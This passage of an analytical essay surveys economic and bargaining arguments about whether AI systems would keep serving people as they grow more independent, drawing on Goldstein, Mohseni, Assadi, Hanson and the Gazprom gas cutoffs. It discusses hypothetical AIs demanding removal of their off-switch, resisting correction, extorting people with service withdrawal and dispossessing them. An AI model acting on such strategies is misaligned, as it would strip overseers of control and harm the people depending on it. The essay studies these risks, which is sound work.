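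A second kind of failure occurs when one side is becoming stronger. Suppose that people and an AI divide one pot of resources this year and another next year. A war now would destroy a fifth of both pots and give the rest to the winner. The AI's chance of winning is 10% this year but will be 90% next year. If people attack now, they can expect 72% of each pot, or 1.44 pots in total. If they wait, the AI could demand at least 72% of next year's pot, which would leave them with at most 1.28 pots even if it let them have all of this year's, so they do better by attacking. If the AI's chance would rise only to 40%, people could count on at least 48% of next year's pot, and a generous enough offer this year would keep the peace.

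The AI could promise to be just as generous next year, but nothing would force it to keep that promise. Goldstein thinks that fast and sudden shifts in power are the most dangerous, and he gives three reasons to expect them from AI: its abilities improve predictably with more data and computing power, they sometimes jump without warning, and they may grow faster if AIs improve themselves.

Some concessions are particularly hard to bargain over because they would themselves shift power. Goldstein's examples are an off-switch and a right for AIs to improve themselves. If an AI threatened to withdraw a service unless people removed its off-switch, they could not treat the removal as a one-time exchange for continued service, because it would leave them weaker when the AI made its next demand.

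Goldstein's third concern is that a conflict would be hard to limit once it began. Human enemies often respect boundaries that both sides recognise, such as a river or the line between soldiers and civilians. These boundaries work partly because each side has something similar to protect. An AI may have no cities, civilians or territory, and its data centres may stand inside human cities. The same difficulty could arise in a dispute over services, where people might see a stoppage as the start of an attack when the AI meant it as a bargaining move.

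He recommends giving AIs property and contract rights to increase trade, since countries that trade seem less likely to fight. He also proposes measuring AI abilities better, to reduce disagreement about who would win, and capping their growth. In the two-year example, more trade would make peace more valuable, but people would still have to worry about how the AI would use its 90% chance of winning next year.

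## The view that an AI which does not need people has no such restraint

Salib and Goldstein make an exception for an AI that has no use for human labour and nothing to fear from a fight with people. Other writers think this could become the norm, since AI companies are openly trying to build systems that can do any work a person can. In their view, people can rely on institutions partly because those institutions need them, and an AI that didn't need people would lose little by cutting them off.

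### Different goals and different needs

An AI could differ from a power company in what it wants or what it needs. The table shows how each difference affects the restraint.

| | Needs people as customers, workers or suppliers | Does not need people |
|---|---|---|
| Final goal is money | An AI sells tax advice to people and rents its computers from them. A cutoff would cost it income, so the restraint is about as strong as for a firm. | An AI trades almost entirely with other AI systems and has a few human customers left. Losing them would cost it next to nothing. |
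| Final goal is something else | An AI searches for prime numbers and sells services to pay for its chips. A cutoff would slow the search, so the restraint holds unless a concession would help the search more. | An AI searches for primes in data centres that its own robots build and power. Losing its trade with people would not slow it down. |

Like Salib and Goldstein, Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, finds that a strange goal makes little difference to this restraint. His example is an AI that wants only to make paperclips and needs zinc, which people own. It will get the zinc in whatever way leaves it best off. If people would punish theft severely enough, it does better by buying the zinc than by stealing it, so even this AI obeys the law.

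An AI that needs people may still treat them badly. Thompson considers an AI that people can neither punish nor escape. It has no reason to pay for zinc, but if it takes everything, people will have little reason to produce more. Suppose it could seize 10 tonnes this year and 2 in each later year, or take a tax of 6 tonnes every year. Taxing is better for the AI if it values each year's zinc more than half as much as the year before's. A patient AI would therefore rule like a rational autocrat, leaving people enough to keep them productive. Some safety researchers want to make AIs short-sighted so that they have less reason to seek power. Thompson warns that this could backfire, because a short-sighted AI would prefer to seize everything at once.

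Even an AI that had only one chance to take from people could not take zinc that nobody had mined yet. People who expected the AI to take their surplus would produce only what they needed themselves. If the AI wanted more and could wait for delivery, its best option would be to pay in advance. But this reasoning holds only if the AI wants what people produce. If its own robots could mine zinc just as cheaply, it would lose nothing when people stopped mining.

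Even an AI that needs people may want something else more. Suppose that customers pay for a tenth of the prime-searching AI's computing power, and that a safety rule prevents it from doubling that power. It could threaten to stop serving them unless they repealed the rule. If they gave in, its computing power would rise by 100%, and if they refused and left, it would fall by 10%. The threat would be worth making if its chance of success were better than 1 in 11, because the concession is worth ten times as much to the AI as its customers are.

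### Institutions that stop relying on people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to whole societies. People steer economies and states deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but these systems also serve people because they can't function without human labour and thought. Kulveit and colleagues think this reliance may matter even more than deliberate control and is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

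In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and around 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn a living, and can afford it because someone else pays for their work. If AI did most of the work, people would lose their main source of spending money unless governments redistributed income on an unprecedented scale.

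Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. In the model, as computing power expands, wages converge to the cost of the computing needed to reproduce a person's work, and labour's share of income approaches zero. Some people might still have jobs, but their work would make up a negligible part of the economy.

This would weaken the restraint on human operators too. The operator in the earlier worked example earned rents of $50 million a year, worth $500 million in total. If data centres came to provide four fifths of those rents and households the rest, cutting off the households would put only $100 million at risk. Poorer households couldn't pay much ransom, so a demand for money would be worth less, but a demand for land or a change in the law might be worth as much as before.

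States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this encouraged governments to educate their populations and extend political rights, and that even dictators have needed police officers who might refuse an order. The closest precedent they give is the rentier state, which needs its citizens less because it lives on income such as oil revenue, and which tends to be less answerable to them. Even a rentier state needs human soldiers, but a state with automated security forces might not.

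The state regulates utilities and imposes their duty to serve, so legal restraint could weaken along with commercial restraint. People might ask the state to make up for lost wages, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would only shift the burden, leaving citizens dependent for their income on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

None of this requires anyone to threaten people. Businesses run by AI might outbid people for land and energy, and markets might stop maintaining the supply chains people need to survive if other uses of the same resources were more profitable.

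In *Why do we need social singularity*, Jedlička (2026) finds this account too deterministic. He objects that feedback in the account always makes matters worse, and that it has society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. But people respond to what they expect a technology to do, and they may organise against it well before it arrives. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but expect companies that profit from AI to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion.

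Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt that the process would run smoothly to its end, but he does less to undermine the claim about what would follow if it did. Timing also matters, because a general strike is a powerful threat only while the economy runs on human labour.

### A model of how much dependence is enough

Mohseni compares this to a case in biology. Mitochondria, the structures that supply energy in most complex cells, have survived inside their hosts for a very long time. But one single-celled organism, *Monocercomonoides*, lost its mitochondrion after acquiring another way to do an essential job the mitochondrion had done. Mohseni uses a bargaining model to examine how much an AI would have to need people for them not to be lost in a similar way.

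People and an AI divide one unit of resources, such as land, energy and materials. People get a share x and the AI gets the rest. The result depends on these quantities:

- Capability, κ, is how much the AI achieves towards its own goal with one unit of resources at full productivity.
- Independence, θ, is the fraction of that productivity it would keep without human help. An AI with a θ of 0 can produce nothing alone, and one with a θ of 1 does not need people at all.
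- Alignment, α, is the weight the AI gives to human welfare. It is 0 for an AI that does not care about people and 1 for an AI that cares about nothing else.
- Human productivity, s, is how many times more productive AI makes the resources that people hold.
- The human cost of conflict, δ, is the fraction of their pre-AI welfare that people lose if bargaining fails.
- The AI's cost of conflict, γ, is the output it loses if bargaining fails, as a fraction of the most it could ever produce.

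The AI is fully productive only if people receive enough to sustain human work, institutions and infrastructure. If they receive less, its productivity falls to θ.

Mohseni compares the outcome with what each side would have if the other did not exist. For people, life without the AI may be much better than their disagreement point. Suppose a breakdown would leave people with half of what they had before AI. They would then accept a deal that left them with 60%. Both sides would gain by agreeing, but people would still be worse off than if they had never built the AI.

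Now take an AI with an alignment of 0, and leave penalties aside. Alone, it would produce θκ. With human help, it would produce κ(1 − x), so it gains from the relationship only if x is less than 1 − θ. People, for their part, need a share of at least 1/s to be as well off as before AI, because they once had all the resources but used them less productively. Both sides can therefore come out ahead only if

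θ < 1 − 1/s

as long as sustaining human work takes no larger share than 1/s. Capability does not appear in this condition. An AI that became ten times as capable would produce ten times as much with people and ten times as much without them, so the largest share it was willing to give up would stay the same.

If AI makes people's resources four times as productive, people need a quarter of the total. The table shows the results for an AI whose capability is 100.

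| Independence θ | AI's output without people | Human share must be below | Can both sides come out ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 40 | 60% | Yes |
| 0.60 | 60 | 40% | Yes |
| 0.75 | 75 | 25% | No |
| 0.90 | 90 | 10% | No |
| 1.00 | 100 | 0% | No |

Progress in AI could affect this result in either direction, because it might make the AI more independent but could also reduce the share that people need. If progress made people's resources 20 times as productive, they would need only 5%, and exchange could work up to an independence of 0.95. At full independence, no increase in productivity would make exchange work, because the AI gains nothing from any share it gives up.

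Penalties can make up for lost dependence. An AI that would lose γ if bargaining failed would give up any share below 1 − θ + γ. At full independence (θ = 1), people who need a quarter of the resources can get it only if γ is above 0.25. At an independence of 0.80, the AI would give up at most 20% without a penalty, but a penalty of 0.10 would raise that limit to 30%. People could then stay as well off as before, though the AI would produce at most 75 with them and could have produced 80 if they had never existed. It would tolerate them only because a conflict would leave it with even less.

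Capability does matter for penalties. If people could destroy 30 units of output, γ would be 0.30 for an AI with a capability of 100 and 0.03 for one with a capability of 1,000. To keep their leverage, people would need to be able to do more damage as the AI became more capable.

If an AI neither needed nor feared people, only caring about them would restrain it. In the same example, with full independence and no penalties, its alignment would have to be at least about 0.80 at a capability of 10 and about 0.975 at a capability of 100. These figures depend on the model's arbitrary units for welfare and output, but the required alignment approaches 1 as capability grows, unless people's own productivity keeps pace.

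That care would also have to survive competition between AI systems. If caring systems leave people a quarter of their resources and others leave nothing, the uncaring ones will grow faster unless monitoring makes them lose at least a quarter of theirs on average. Catching 40% of them and confiscating half their resources would not be enough, because the average loss would be only 20%.

### Why being needed may not be enough

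If the condition on θ holds, some deal would leave both sides better off, but they may not agree on it. Mohseni also gives the AI a level of bargaining power, which represents advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to commit to a position. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power offers people only enough to get their agreement and keep them working.

An AI could keep over 90% of the resources even if it could produce nothing without people. In this example, people still need 25% of the resources to be as well off as before, but they would lose half their former welfare if bargaining failed. If sustaining human work takes only 5%, the AI can offer them about 9.5%, which they would accept because refusing would leave them no better off.

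Mohseni traces one hypothetical path along which an AI gains independence and bargaining power together. A deal that benefits both sides remains possible until independence reaches about two thirds, but from about one third, the deal they actually reach leaves people worse off than before AI. He also tested over 16,000 combinations of assumptions. A mutually beneficial deal was possible in 62% of them, but without any alignment it occurred in only 37%. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose and are not probabilities, and he assumes that bargaining power rises with capability. Still, the results show that it is risky for people to assume an AI will treat them well just because it needs them.

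People may have little leverage even over an AI that can't work without them, because it may not need any particular group. Suppose an AI needs one town to maintain its power lines, and ten towns could do the job equally well. Each would undercut the others until the winner was no better off than if it had made no deal. The towns would have leverage only if they bargained together or if one controlled something the others couldn't supply. Restrepo finds much the same for wages, except that the competition comes from computers.

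This matters for proposals to govern AI by controlling chips and data centres, since only those who control them gain the leverage. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of the population controls an input that the AI needs. These people stay better off than before AI until its independence passes 92%, even if it does not care about them. At an independence of 50%, everyone else is already better off only if the AI cares about them a great deal. The gap arises because he assumes that everyone else has less bargaining power and more to lose from a conflict. These assumptions are plausible for people who rely on a service that somebody else controls.

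If several AIs bid for human help, competition could raise the human share to at most 1 − θ, the full value of that help. Copies of one model might not compete. As Thompson describes, competition also gives each AI a reason to take less if people can move their production to a rival that takes less. That protection, too, lasts only as long as the AIs want what people produce.

### What the model implies about service cutoffs

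Mohseni's model measures how well off people are. The two sides know each other's position and divide the resources in a single bargain, so a threat can change the terms without anyone carrying it out. The model can therefore predict that people will give up a lot to keep a service running, but it cannot predict whether or how often anyone will cut the service off. It also leaves out reputation and repeated dealing, on which the restraint in Klein and Leffler's theory depends.

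An AI with an independence of 0.90 would still lose a tenth of its output if it ended all dealings with people, and any deterrent would have to come from that loss. The loss would do much less to deter a short stoppage.

Mohseni also considers what people would lose in a conflict, whether from fighting or from an AI outbidding them for land and energy. They could suffer similar losses if an AI cut off a service after they had given up the alternatives. Suppose that people are three times as well off with an AI-run economy as they were before AI, but have closed the old banks and forgotten how to run the old warehouses. If the AI stopped, they might have only 40% of what they had before AI. It could then demand everything they had gained from AI and over half of what they had before, and they would still be better off agreeing.

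The date of comparison therefore matters. In the model, an AI that takes nothing from people leaves them as well off as they were before it existed. That is true only if they can go back to how they lived then.

### Whether an independent AI would want anything from people

Mohseni's finding that an independent AI would need almost perfect alignment depends on a premise he calls insatiable goals. Under this premise, as the AI becomes more capable, an extra unit of resources becomes more valuable to it relative to its value to people. An AI that wanted to find only the first million primes would not fit the premise, because it would soon have no use for more resources. When Mohseni changed the model so that the value of the AI's goal did not grow with its capability, none of the cases he tested required near-perfect alignment.

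Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* recommends that developers satisfy any unintended preferences an AI may have acquired that would take little to satisfy. It argues that refusing would needlessly turn a cooperative situation into an adversarial one. The post recommends satisfying them only while developers have not caught the AI behaving dangerously, and only if doing so does not make the AI much less useful or risk making it more ambitious.

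*Can the AI be satisfied*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues more pessimistically that an AI will probably have many preferences, and that one insatiable preference makes the whole set insatiable. For example, a person can easily get enough oxygen, but most people would take an easy way to become much richer.

The argument is correct about what an AI would do if it could take more resources without losing anything. If taking them carried a risk, how strongly it preferred having more would matter too. An AI that was already getting most of what it wanted might not risk destruction for a slight improvement. Concessions that people can easily make are therefore likely to be most useful while people can still impose penalties, and may do little once they can't.

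Even a modest goal can bring an AI into conflict with people over control. Mohseni considers people who value both resources and the ability to correct an AI. The AI has a reason to resist a correction that would stop it from pursuing its goal. The more likely people are to correct the AI, the more it must care about them to accept their power to do so.

Barnett argues in *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), and in the discussion below it, that independence would also take away much of an AI's motive for doing harm. As people came to matter less to the economy, an AI could harm them more easily but would gain less from it. He compares people in that position to today's hunter-gatherers, who almost never stand in the way of anyone's plans. If hunter-gatherers controlled the world's major governments, people who disagreed with their policies would have a reason to oppose them.

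Barnett anticipates the objection that people might be more like wild animals, which humans often kill unintentionally when they clear forests. He gives three reasons to expect a better outcome. People can negotiate and make agreements, which makes them easier to accommodate. AIs may adopt norms against harming weaker agents because each AI could one day be weaker than its successors. And people might enhance their abilities enough to stay involved.

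Unlike wild animals, people can negotiate, but this helps them only if they have something to offer or if accommodating them takes very little. The argument from norms holds only if AIs count people among the weaker agents that the norms protect and expect their successors to follow the same norms.

Mohseni accepts that an AI might leave people alone if it could get what it wanted without taking anything they had. People would then be no worse off than before AI. But an AI with an open-ended goal would want their resources.

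The researcher Steven Byrnes raised a different objection in the discussion with Barnett. Barnett had cited the theory that two rational sides can usually find a bargain that both prefer to fighting, and Byrnes replied that such a bargain may be extortion. An AI might agree not to release a pandemic in return for twice its current wealth. Both sides would prefer this to a pandemic, but the same AI or another one could demand much more five minutes later. A threat to stop an essential service would work the same way.

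Barnett answered that people would probably still be better off than if AI had never existed, because AI would make the economy much larger, though he acknowledged that he had not fully defended this. Under Mohseni's model, a defence would have to establish that the AI cares about people or would lose something without them. Growth reduces the share of output needed to keep people well off, but an AI that meets neither condition has no reason to provide even that share.

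To coerce people, an AI must want something from them. An AI that can produce everything without people might still want something they control. For example, it might have its own factories and power stations while people still held its off-switch or lived on land it wanted. It would then have a reason to threaten them and would lose little trade if it did. This is probably the most dangerous combination for service withdrawal, and only penalties or its own values would restrain the AI.

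An AI that wanted nothing people controlled would have no reason to threaten them, but it would also have no commercial reason to keep serving them. It might shut down a payment network to use the computers for something else. This would not count as service withdrawal as defined earlier, because the AI would not be trying to gain anything from the people it cut off. The result could be worse for them than a threat, because they could not get the service back by meeting a demand.

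The comparison with hunter-gatherers is weakest here, because they feed themselves and are not harmed by being ignored, while people who could no longer run their own power grids and payment systems would need an AI's continued help. They could try to offer it something in return. Thompson suggests that people might bribe even a self-sufficient AI to reduce harmful side effects such as pollution, and that the greater the harm, the harder they would try. But they would need something the AI valued more than what it had to give up, and a self-sufficient AI might want nothing they had.

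Whether the AI keeps a service running could therefore depend on how many resources the service uses. An AI that cared about people only slightly might not leave them a quarter of the world's resources, but it might well keep a payment network going if that took a millionth of its computing power. Supplying eight billion people with food and electricity would take far more. Advance notice would matter almost as much, since people could build a replacement if they had ten years' warning, but not if they learned on the day the service ended.

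## The view that an AI would still depend on property and law

An AI that could do without people might still need other AIs. It might buy electricity from one, sell designs to another and save for a time when newer systems had taken over its work. All of this would require reasonably secure property. Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* (2026) that this dependence would protect people too. Even if no human did any useful work, AIs that owned property would hesitate to dispossess people, because a seizure on that scale would make everyone's property less secure, including the AIs' own.

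Assadi works at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers. Once AIs have goals that persist from one task to the next, he would give them the right to earn wages, refuse work, make contracts and own whatever a person can own. Salib and Goldstein propose similar rights but assume AIs would want human labour. In Assadi's version, people could live entirely on rents and dividends.

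### Why 49 states do not seize Alaska

In Assadi's account, property has two main functions. It settles who may use what, so nobody has to go door to door each evening looking for an empty house. It also rewards effort, since a restaurant owner who keeps the profits has more reason to clean the floors than an employee on a fixed salary.

Neither job requires a natural liking for property. Hunter-gatherers have had little property, and some bands ridiculed, shunned and eventually killed skilled hunters who would not share. Assadi describes secure property as a *focal point*, an arrangement that everyone follows because they expect everyone else to. AIs could therefore respect it without human instincts.

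Assadi's main illustration is Alaska, where everything the federal government does not own is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. He thinks goodwill towards Alaskans explains only part of the other states' restraint. The larger reason is that people elsewhere would wonder who was next and would work and invest less, so there would be less to buy even for those who kept everything they had.

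A simple calculation suggests that this restraint could survive even if people became relatively poor. Suppose AIs own 95% of all property and people own 5%. Seizing the human share would raise the AIs' share from 95% to 100%. But if the precedent increased each AI's chance of later losing everything by more than 5 percentage points, the AIs would be worse off on average. If people owned half of all property, the added risk would have to exceed 50 points. A smaller perceived risk is therefore enough to protect people when they own less, though the AIs must still perceive some risk.

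### What happened under war communism

Assadi's historical evidence comes from Russia between 1918 and 1921. Under a policy later known as war communism, the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned food and suppressed private trade. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an AXRP interview with Filan, Assadi said that industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40% and urban wages by about two thirds.

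*Russia's Home Front, 1914-1922* (Harrison and Markevich, 2012) gives similar figures for the territory that became the Soviet Union. The table shows each figure as a percentage of its 1913 level.

| | 1917 | 1920 | 1921 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale industry | 73 | 17 | 16 |
| Small-scale industry | 78 | 44 | 49 |
| Agriculture | 80 | 50 | 45 |
| National income per head | 77 | 41 | 37 |

Assadi's figure of an 80% fall is about right for large-scale industry, but industry as a whole fell by around three quarters. Part of the decline came before the Bolsheviks took power. Agriculture fell by 37% between 1917 and 1920, close to his figure for grain. Money wages fell much further than he said, to 4% of their prewar value, but factories also paid workers in goods.

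Russia was fighting a civil war in these years, so confiscation may not have caused the collapse. Markevich and Harrison (2011), in *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery*, found that half of the fall in large-scale industry came in 1918, before the heaviest fighting, and that the economy did not recover as the fighting died away. Between 1917 and 1919, peasants also cut their sowing by 12% in provinces the fighting never reached and by a fifth in provinces it did. Markevich and Harrison conclude that confiscation probably did more damage than combat, although bad weather contributed to the famine of 1921.

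This is good evidence that mass confiscation can ruin an economy, but the state was taking from the people who grew the food and ran the factories. The people in Assadi's scenario would be more like Russia's landed aristocracy, whose estates were among the first property the Bolsheviks confiscated. Peasant communities took most of that land for themselves, and the policy won the Bolsheviks some loyalty. By the summer of 1918, the state was requisitioning the peasants' grain. The peasants would have been right to fear the precedent when they took the land, but they took it anyway, and Assadi's argument requires AIs to show more foresight than they did.

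### Whether weaker AIs would see themselves as next

Filan mainly objected that AIs could distinguish between those who produce something and those who don't. Alaskans work, so dispossessing them would alarm other people who work. An AI that was still useful could dispossess idle humans without feeling threatened.

Assadi replied that useful AIs would expect to become useless themselves, which is close to Barnett's argument about norms. Suppose there are three kinds of AI, A, B and C, in increasing order of ability. The A systems earn wages today, but they can see that B and C will eventually do everything better. The A systems will then have savings and nothing to sell, which is the position people are already in. A rule that allowed the useless to lose their property would therefore eventually hurt the A systems too.

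Filan pointed out that engineers might design AIs to accept upgrades, so an AI would never have to become obsolete. Assadi asked why people could not upgrade themselves too. Filan thought this would be harder because human brains did not evolve to accept upgrades.

Assadi also argued that not every AI has to be afraid, because AIs that will never become obsolete may still employ or trade with others that will. Suppose the strongest AIs do 60% of the work and weaker ones 40%. If the strongest dispossessed people, the weaker ones might strike or demand higher wages. Filan objected that the strongest could destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers, which no conqueror of Alaska could do. Assadi replied that the weaker AIs could wreck the computers first. He also thought an economy might always need small, cheap systems for repetitive work, in which case the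 strongest would only have to build more of them.

An obsolete AI would still be an AI, however, so if AIs drew the line between themselves and people, an AI could support seizing people's property and expect to keep its own savings. Assadi doubts that they would choose this line, since most natural divisions between groups do not lead to wars of extermination and future coalitions might well include both people and AIs. He adds that denying AIs rights would sharpen the division, because slave revolts have often led to massacres of free people. These are reasons to think that AIs might not choose this line, but not that it would be unstable if they did.

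### Whether AIs could coordinate without people

Property helps agents who cannot otherwise rely on one another, so AIs that could coordinate perfectly would have little need for it. Assadi thinks perfect coordination is unlikely, because hidden strength and unenforceable promises, the obstacles Goldstein sees between people and AIs, would also exist among AIs. Showing each other their code might not help much, because neural networks are hard to interpret. The AIs could jointly build another AI to enforce their agreement, but one of them might hide a flaw in the enforcer.

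AIs that were merely much better than people at coordinating might still shut people out. Assadi compares people in that position to a man selling ice cream on a beach. The seller could not understand Amazon's software or corporate structure, but Amazon does not seize his goods. However, a state stronger than Amazon also protects him, which makes the comparison less reassuring.

Filan's comparison with farm animals is harder to answer. Animals seem to understand not wanting to be killed, yet people eat them, and hardly anyone stops for fear that future AIs might follow the example. Assadi replied that animals don't respect a rule against killing either, and that most people have never considered the precedent, whereas AIs would know that stronger AIs were coming. But Filan's impression was that most people who work on AI risk are not vegetarians, even though they have more reason than most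 to consider the precedent. This anecdotal evidence suggests that fear of setting a precedent can be a weak motive when the victims seem very different from oneself.

### Tasmania and the Cherokees

People who worry about AI sometimes point to conquests in which a more advanced society took what it wanted. Assadi argues that total dispossession was rare. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule, and the Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility.

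Assadi finds Tasmania the most plausible exception. Rising seas had cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its small population had gradually lost much of its technology. When the British arrived, they found no Tasmanian authority to negotiate with. They killed many of the inhabitants and moved most of the survivors to a penal colony, where they died out. Assadi attributes this outcome to the enormous gap in capability and the lack of a shared property system. Filan suggested that the gap between AIs and people might eventually be as large. Assadi answered that by then AIs and people would have shared a property system for a long time.

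After dispossessing the Tasmanians, the settlers went on buying, selling and inheriting land under British law, and the dispossession did not make them doubt their own titles. A property system can therefore survive the complete exclusion of one group.

The Cherokees are a harder case for the argument that a shared system would protect people. They had signed treaties with the United States and adopted modern farming and an American-style government, but Andrew Jackson's administration took their land anyway and sent them to Oklahoma. Assadi considers this irrational as well as unjust, because it gave tribes further west good reason to fight instead of negotiating. But the precedent frightened those tribes because they could imagine themselves in the Cherokees' place, and it did not stop white Americans from investing in land. For the argument to hold, weaker AIs would have to identify with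 people as the western tribes did with the Cherokees.

Filan also worried that a single violation could set off others. If each of 100 independent AIs had a 0.5% chance of seizing something, there would be a 39% chance that at least one would do so. Assadi agreed this was concerning but thought AIs might police one another to protect the system.

Assadi accepts that property rights would do little to protect people from one AI, or a closely coordinated group, that quickly outgrew the rest of the economy and no longer needed it. He puts the risk of human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5 to 10% if his advice is followed, and perhaps twice that otherwise. Part of the benefit would come from the incentives of AI companies, because a company whose AIs could keep their wages would recover its training costs only if it built AIs that wanted to pay it back. Filan objected that a company able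 to do this could make its AIs safe without giving them property. Assadi replied that the values of later AIs might drift, and property rights would then be a further safeguard.

### Hanson on law and values

The economist Robin Hanson made a related argument in *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He asked readers to imagine that they had to move to another country. He argued that they would look for somewhere they could prosper, buy what they liked cheaply and live without much fear of theft or violence, rather than choose by the inhabitants' answers to a survey of values.

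Hanson thinks people should judge future robots in the same way. As long as robots are not vastly more capable than people, the best robots to have are productive and law-abiding. Once they are vastly more capable, people would be like retirees, with few skills to sell but with savings that the law could protect. He expects this to go well if robots keep the peace with people through the same law that robots use among themselves.

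*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, an early reply to Hanson, points out that an AI that wanted people to be happy would be far better for them than one that merely traded with them. But outsiders would have trouble checking what it wanted. Checking whether a company gives its workers proper toilet breaks is already hard, and checking whether its decisions about breaks are the best by some agreed set of values is virtually impossible. Compliance with rules is easier to check, so the reply concludes that law is likely to matter more, unless one AI becomes so powerful so quickly that only its programmer has any say.

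Hanson allows that values have some weak effects. For example, some goods are cheaper and easier to find where many people want them, so a newcomer benefits from having neighbours with similar tastes. This effect might not be weak among machines. A retiree who moves abroad can count on finding food because everyone there eats. If people were the only customers for food, a retiree with secure savings could not be sure that anyone would think food worth growing.

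### Respecting property without continuing to supply

Assadi and Hanson are mainly concerned with theft and violence. Property law forbids an AI from taking someone's house, but it doesn't require the AI to sell that person electricity. Assadi's proposal would give AIs a legal right to withdraw services, since they could refuse work. When Filan described a future in which productive AIs were happy to sell to people, Assadi accepted the description, but respect for property does not guarantee that willingness.

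Russia had already experienced this problem before the Bolsheviks took power. During the First World War, factories turned to military production, and the goods that peasants wanted became scarce and expensive. According to Harrison and Markevich, peasants then sold less food, and sales fell much more than production. Russia had exported 10 million tons of grain in 1913, and officials expected that much grain to go to the army and war workers instead, but it never reached the market. The peasants kept the grain they owned because money bought them so little. Food shortages in the cities led to the protests that brought down the tsar.

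Secure property would at least give people money to spend, and an operator loses revenue by cutting off a landlord just as it does by cutting off a worker. But if people provided only 5% of the $500 million in future rents from the earlier example, cutting them all off would put $25 million at risk. Assadi expects AIs to own most property eventually, so this restraint would probably weaken even if nobody stole anything.

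A threat might look like a legal sale rather than an attack on property. An operator could offer to keep a city's power on in return for its land, and the residents might sign the land over. Assadi told Filan about a similar case, Thomas Jefferson's plan for American Indian tribes to give up most of their land in exchange for ploughs or training in modern farming. Assadi called this a "semi-coerced sale" and considered it economically rational, though he did not call it just. AIs could therefore respect property in this formal sense and still leave people with much less of it.

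### What would oblige an operator to keep serving

People could use their property to buy a binding promise of supply. If an operator had agreed to power a city for 20 years, stopping early would break a contract, and AIs that relied on contracts with one another would have a reason to object. But the operator could threaten to stop when the contract came up for renewal, without breaking any promise. The contract could reduce this risk by requiring long notice.

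Compensation for a broken contract would be of little use to a city with no other supplier. The city would be better protected if it owned the power station and hired an AI to run it, which Assadi's system would allow. The AI could still quit, but it would leave the equipment behind. The city would then need another AI, or enough trained people, to take over.

A duty to serve would go further by removing the operator's freedom to turn away customers who can pay. It would need a price limit, or the operator could comply while charging more than anyone could afford. The duty would be easier to enforce against a blackout than against a gradual decline in quality.

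Assadi's argument supports a duty to serve less strongly than it supports property. Every owner benefits from a rule against theft, but a duty to serve burdens operators. AIs would be most likely to support such a duty for services they used themselves. A retired AI would need electricity and a way to make payments, and its savings would be worthless if nobody would sell to it. It would have no similar interest in the food supply. Even a duty that included serving people would restrain operators only while they stood to lose by breaking it, as Mohseni argues of institutions in general.

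Damage to the operator's reputation among other AIs could impose some of that cost. In the same example, AI customers provide the remaining $475 million of the operator's rents. If a threat against people were worth $300 million, it would be unprofitable only if the operator also lost about 58% of its AI business. Those customers might leave if they expected similar treatment, but they would have little reason to if they thought the operator would threaten only people.

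AIs might also strike in support of people, as Assadi imagines weaker AIs doing after a mass seizure. That could be a much stronger deterrent than losing customers. But AIs organised well enough to strike on people's behalf could also strike to demand something from them, and Assadi's proposal would give AIs the right to refuse work.

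## Whether lost revenue has held human operators back

All of these views assume that the need for customers keeps power companies and platforms from cutting people off. Several human operators have done so anyway in the past 25 years, some for money and some for political ends. Their cases give a rough idea of how much lost revenue mattered to them.

### Gazprom's cutoffs in Europe

Gazprom, which the Russian state controls, has a monopoly on exporting Russian gas by pipeline. Europe was its main market. According to the International Energy Agency, Russian pipelines delivered about 140 billion cubic metres of gas to the European Union in 2021.

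Gazprom began by holding back part of its supply. In the autumn of 2021 it met its long-term contracts but sold little gas beyond them, although prices were unusually high. The agency estimated that Gazprom's exports to Europe in the last quarter were 25% lower than a year earlier. At the time, Russia was pressing Germany to approve Nord Stream 2, a new pipeline under the Baltic.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it demanded that European buyers pay for gas in roubles. Poland and Bulgaria refused, and Gazprom cut them off in April. Over the summer Gazprom reduced the flow through the older Nord Stream pipeline to 40% of capacity, then 20%, then zero, and blamed turbine repairs. In September a Kremlin spokesman explicitly linked a full resumption to the lifting of Western sanctions. Explosions wrecked most of the pipeline later that month.

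Reuters' *Russia's Gazprom Sees Worst Loss in Decades as European Gas Sales Collapse* reports that Gazprom's gas supplies to Europe fell 55.6% in 2023 to 28.3 billion cubic metres, which implies about 64 billion in 2022.

European countries bought liquefied gas from elsewhere, used less gas and filled their storage sites before winter. This was expensive, and some of the damage may be permanent. In *Gazprom faces decade-long journey trying to recover lost revenues from Ukraine war* (Hogg, 2024), the head of the German energy company RWE predicts that some energy-intensive industry will never return. But Europe kept supporting Ukraine and maintained its sanctions, so Russia did not get the concession it had asked for.

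### What the break with Europe cost

Gazprom lost 629 billion roubles ($6.9 billion) in 2023, its first annual loss in over 20 years, after a profit of 1.2 trillion roubles in 2022. Bloomberg's *Russian gas giant Gazprom, hammered by Western sanctions, makes first loss* (2024) reported that Gazprom's revenue from gas had fallen by 40%, to 4.88 trillion roubles. Most of the change in these figures had immediate causes other than the cutoffs.

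Vakulenko (2025), in *How Has Russia's Gazprom Gone From Record Losses to Mega-Profits?*, attributes the fall in gas revenue mainly to prices dropping from their record levels in 2021 and 2022. Gazprom's total revenue in 2023 was still higher than in 2019, at 8.5 trillion roubles against 7.6 trillion. He traces the loss to a higher gas extraction tax, which the government imposed to pay for the war and which cost Gazprom 1.3 trillion roubles, and to 1.15 trillion in asset write-offs, mostly in Europe. Without these, the company would have made a profit of very roughly 1.8 trillion before any extra profits tax.

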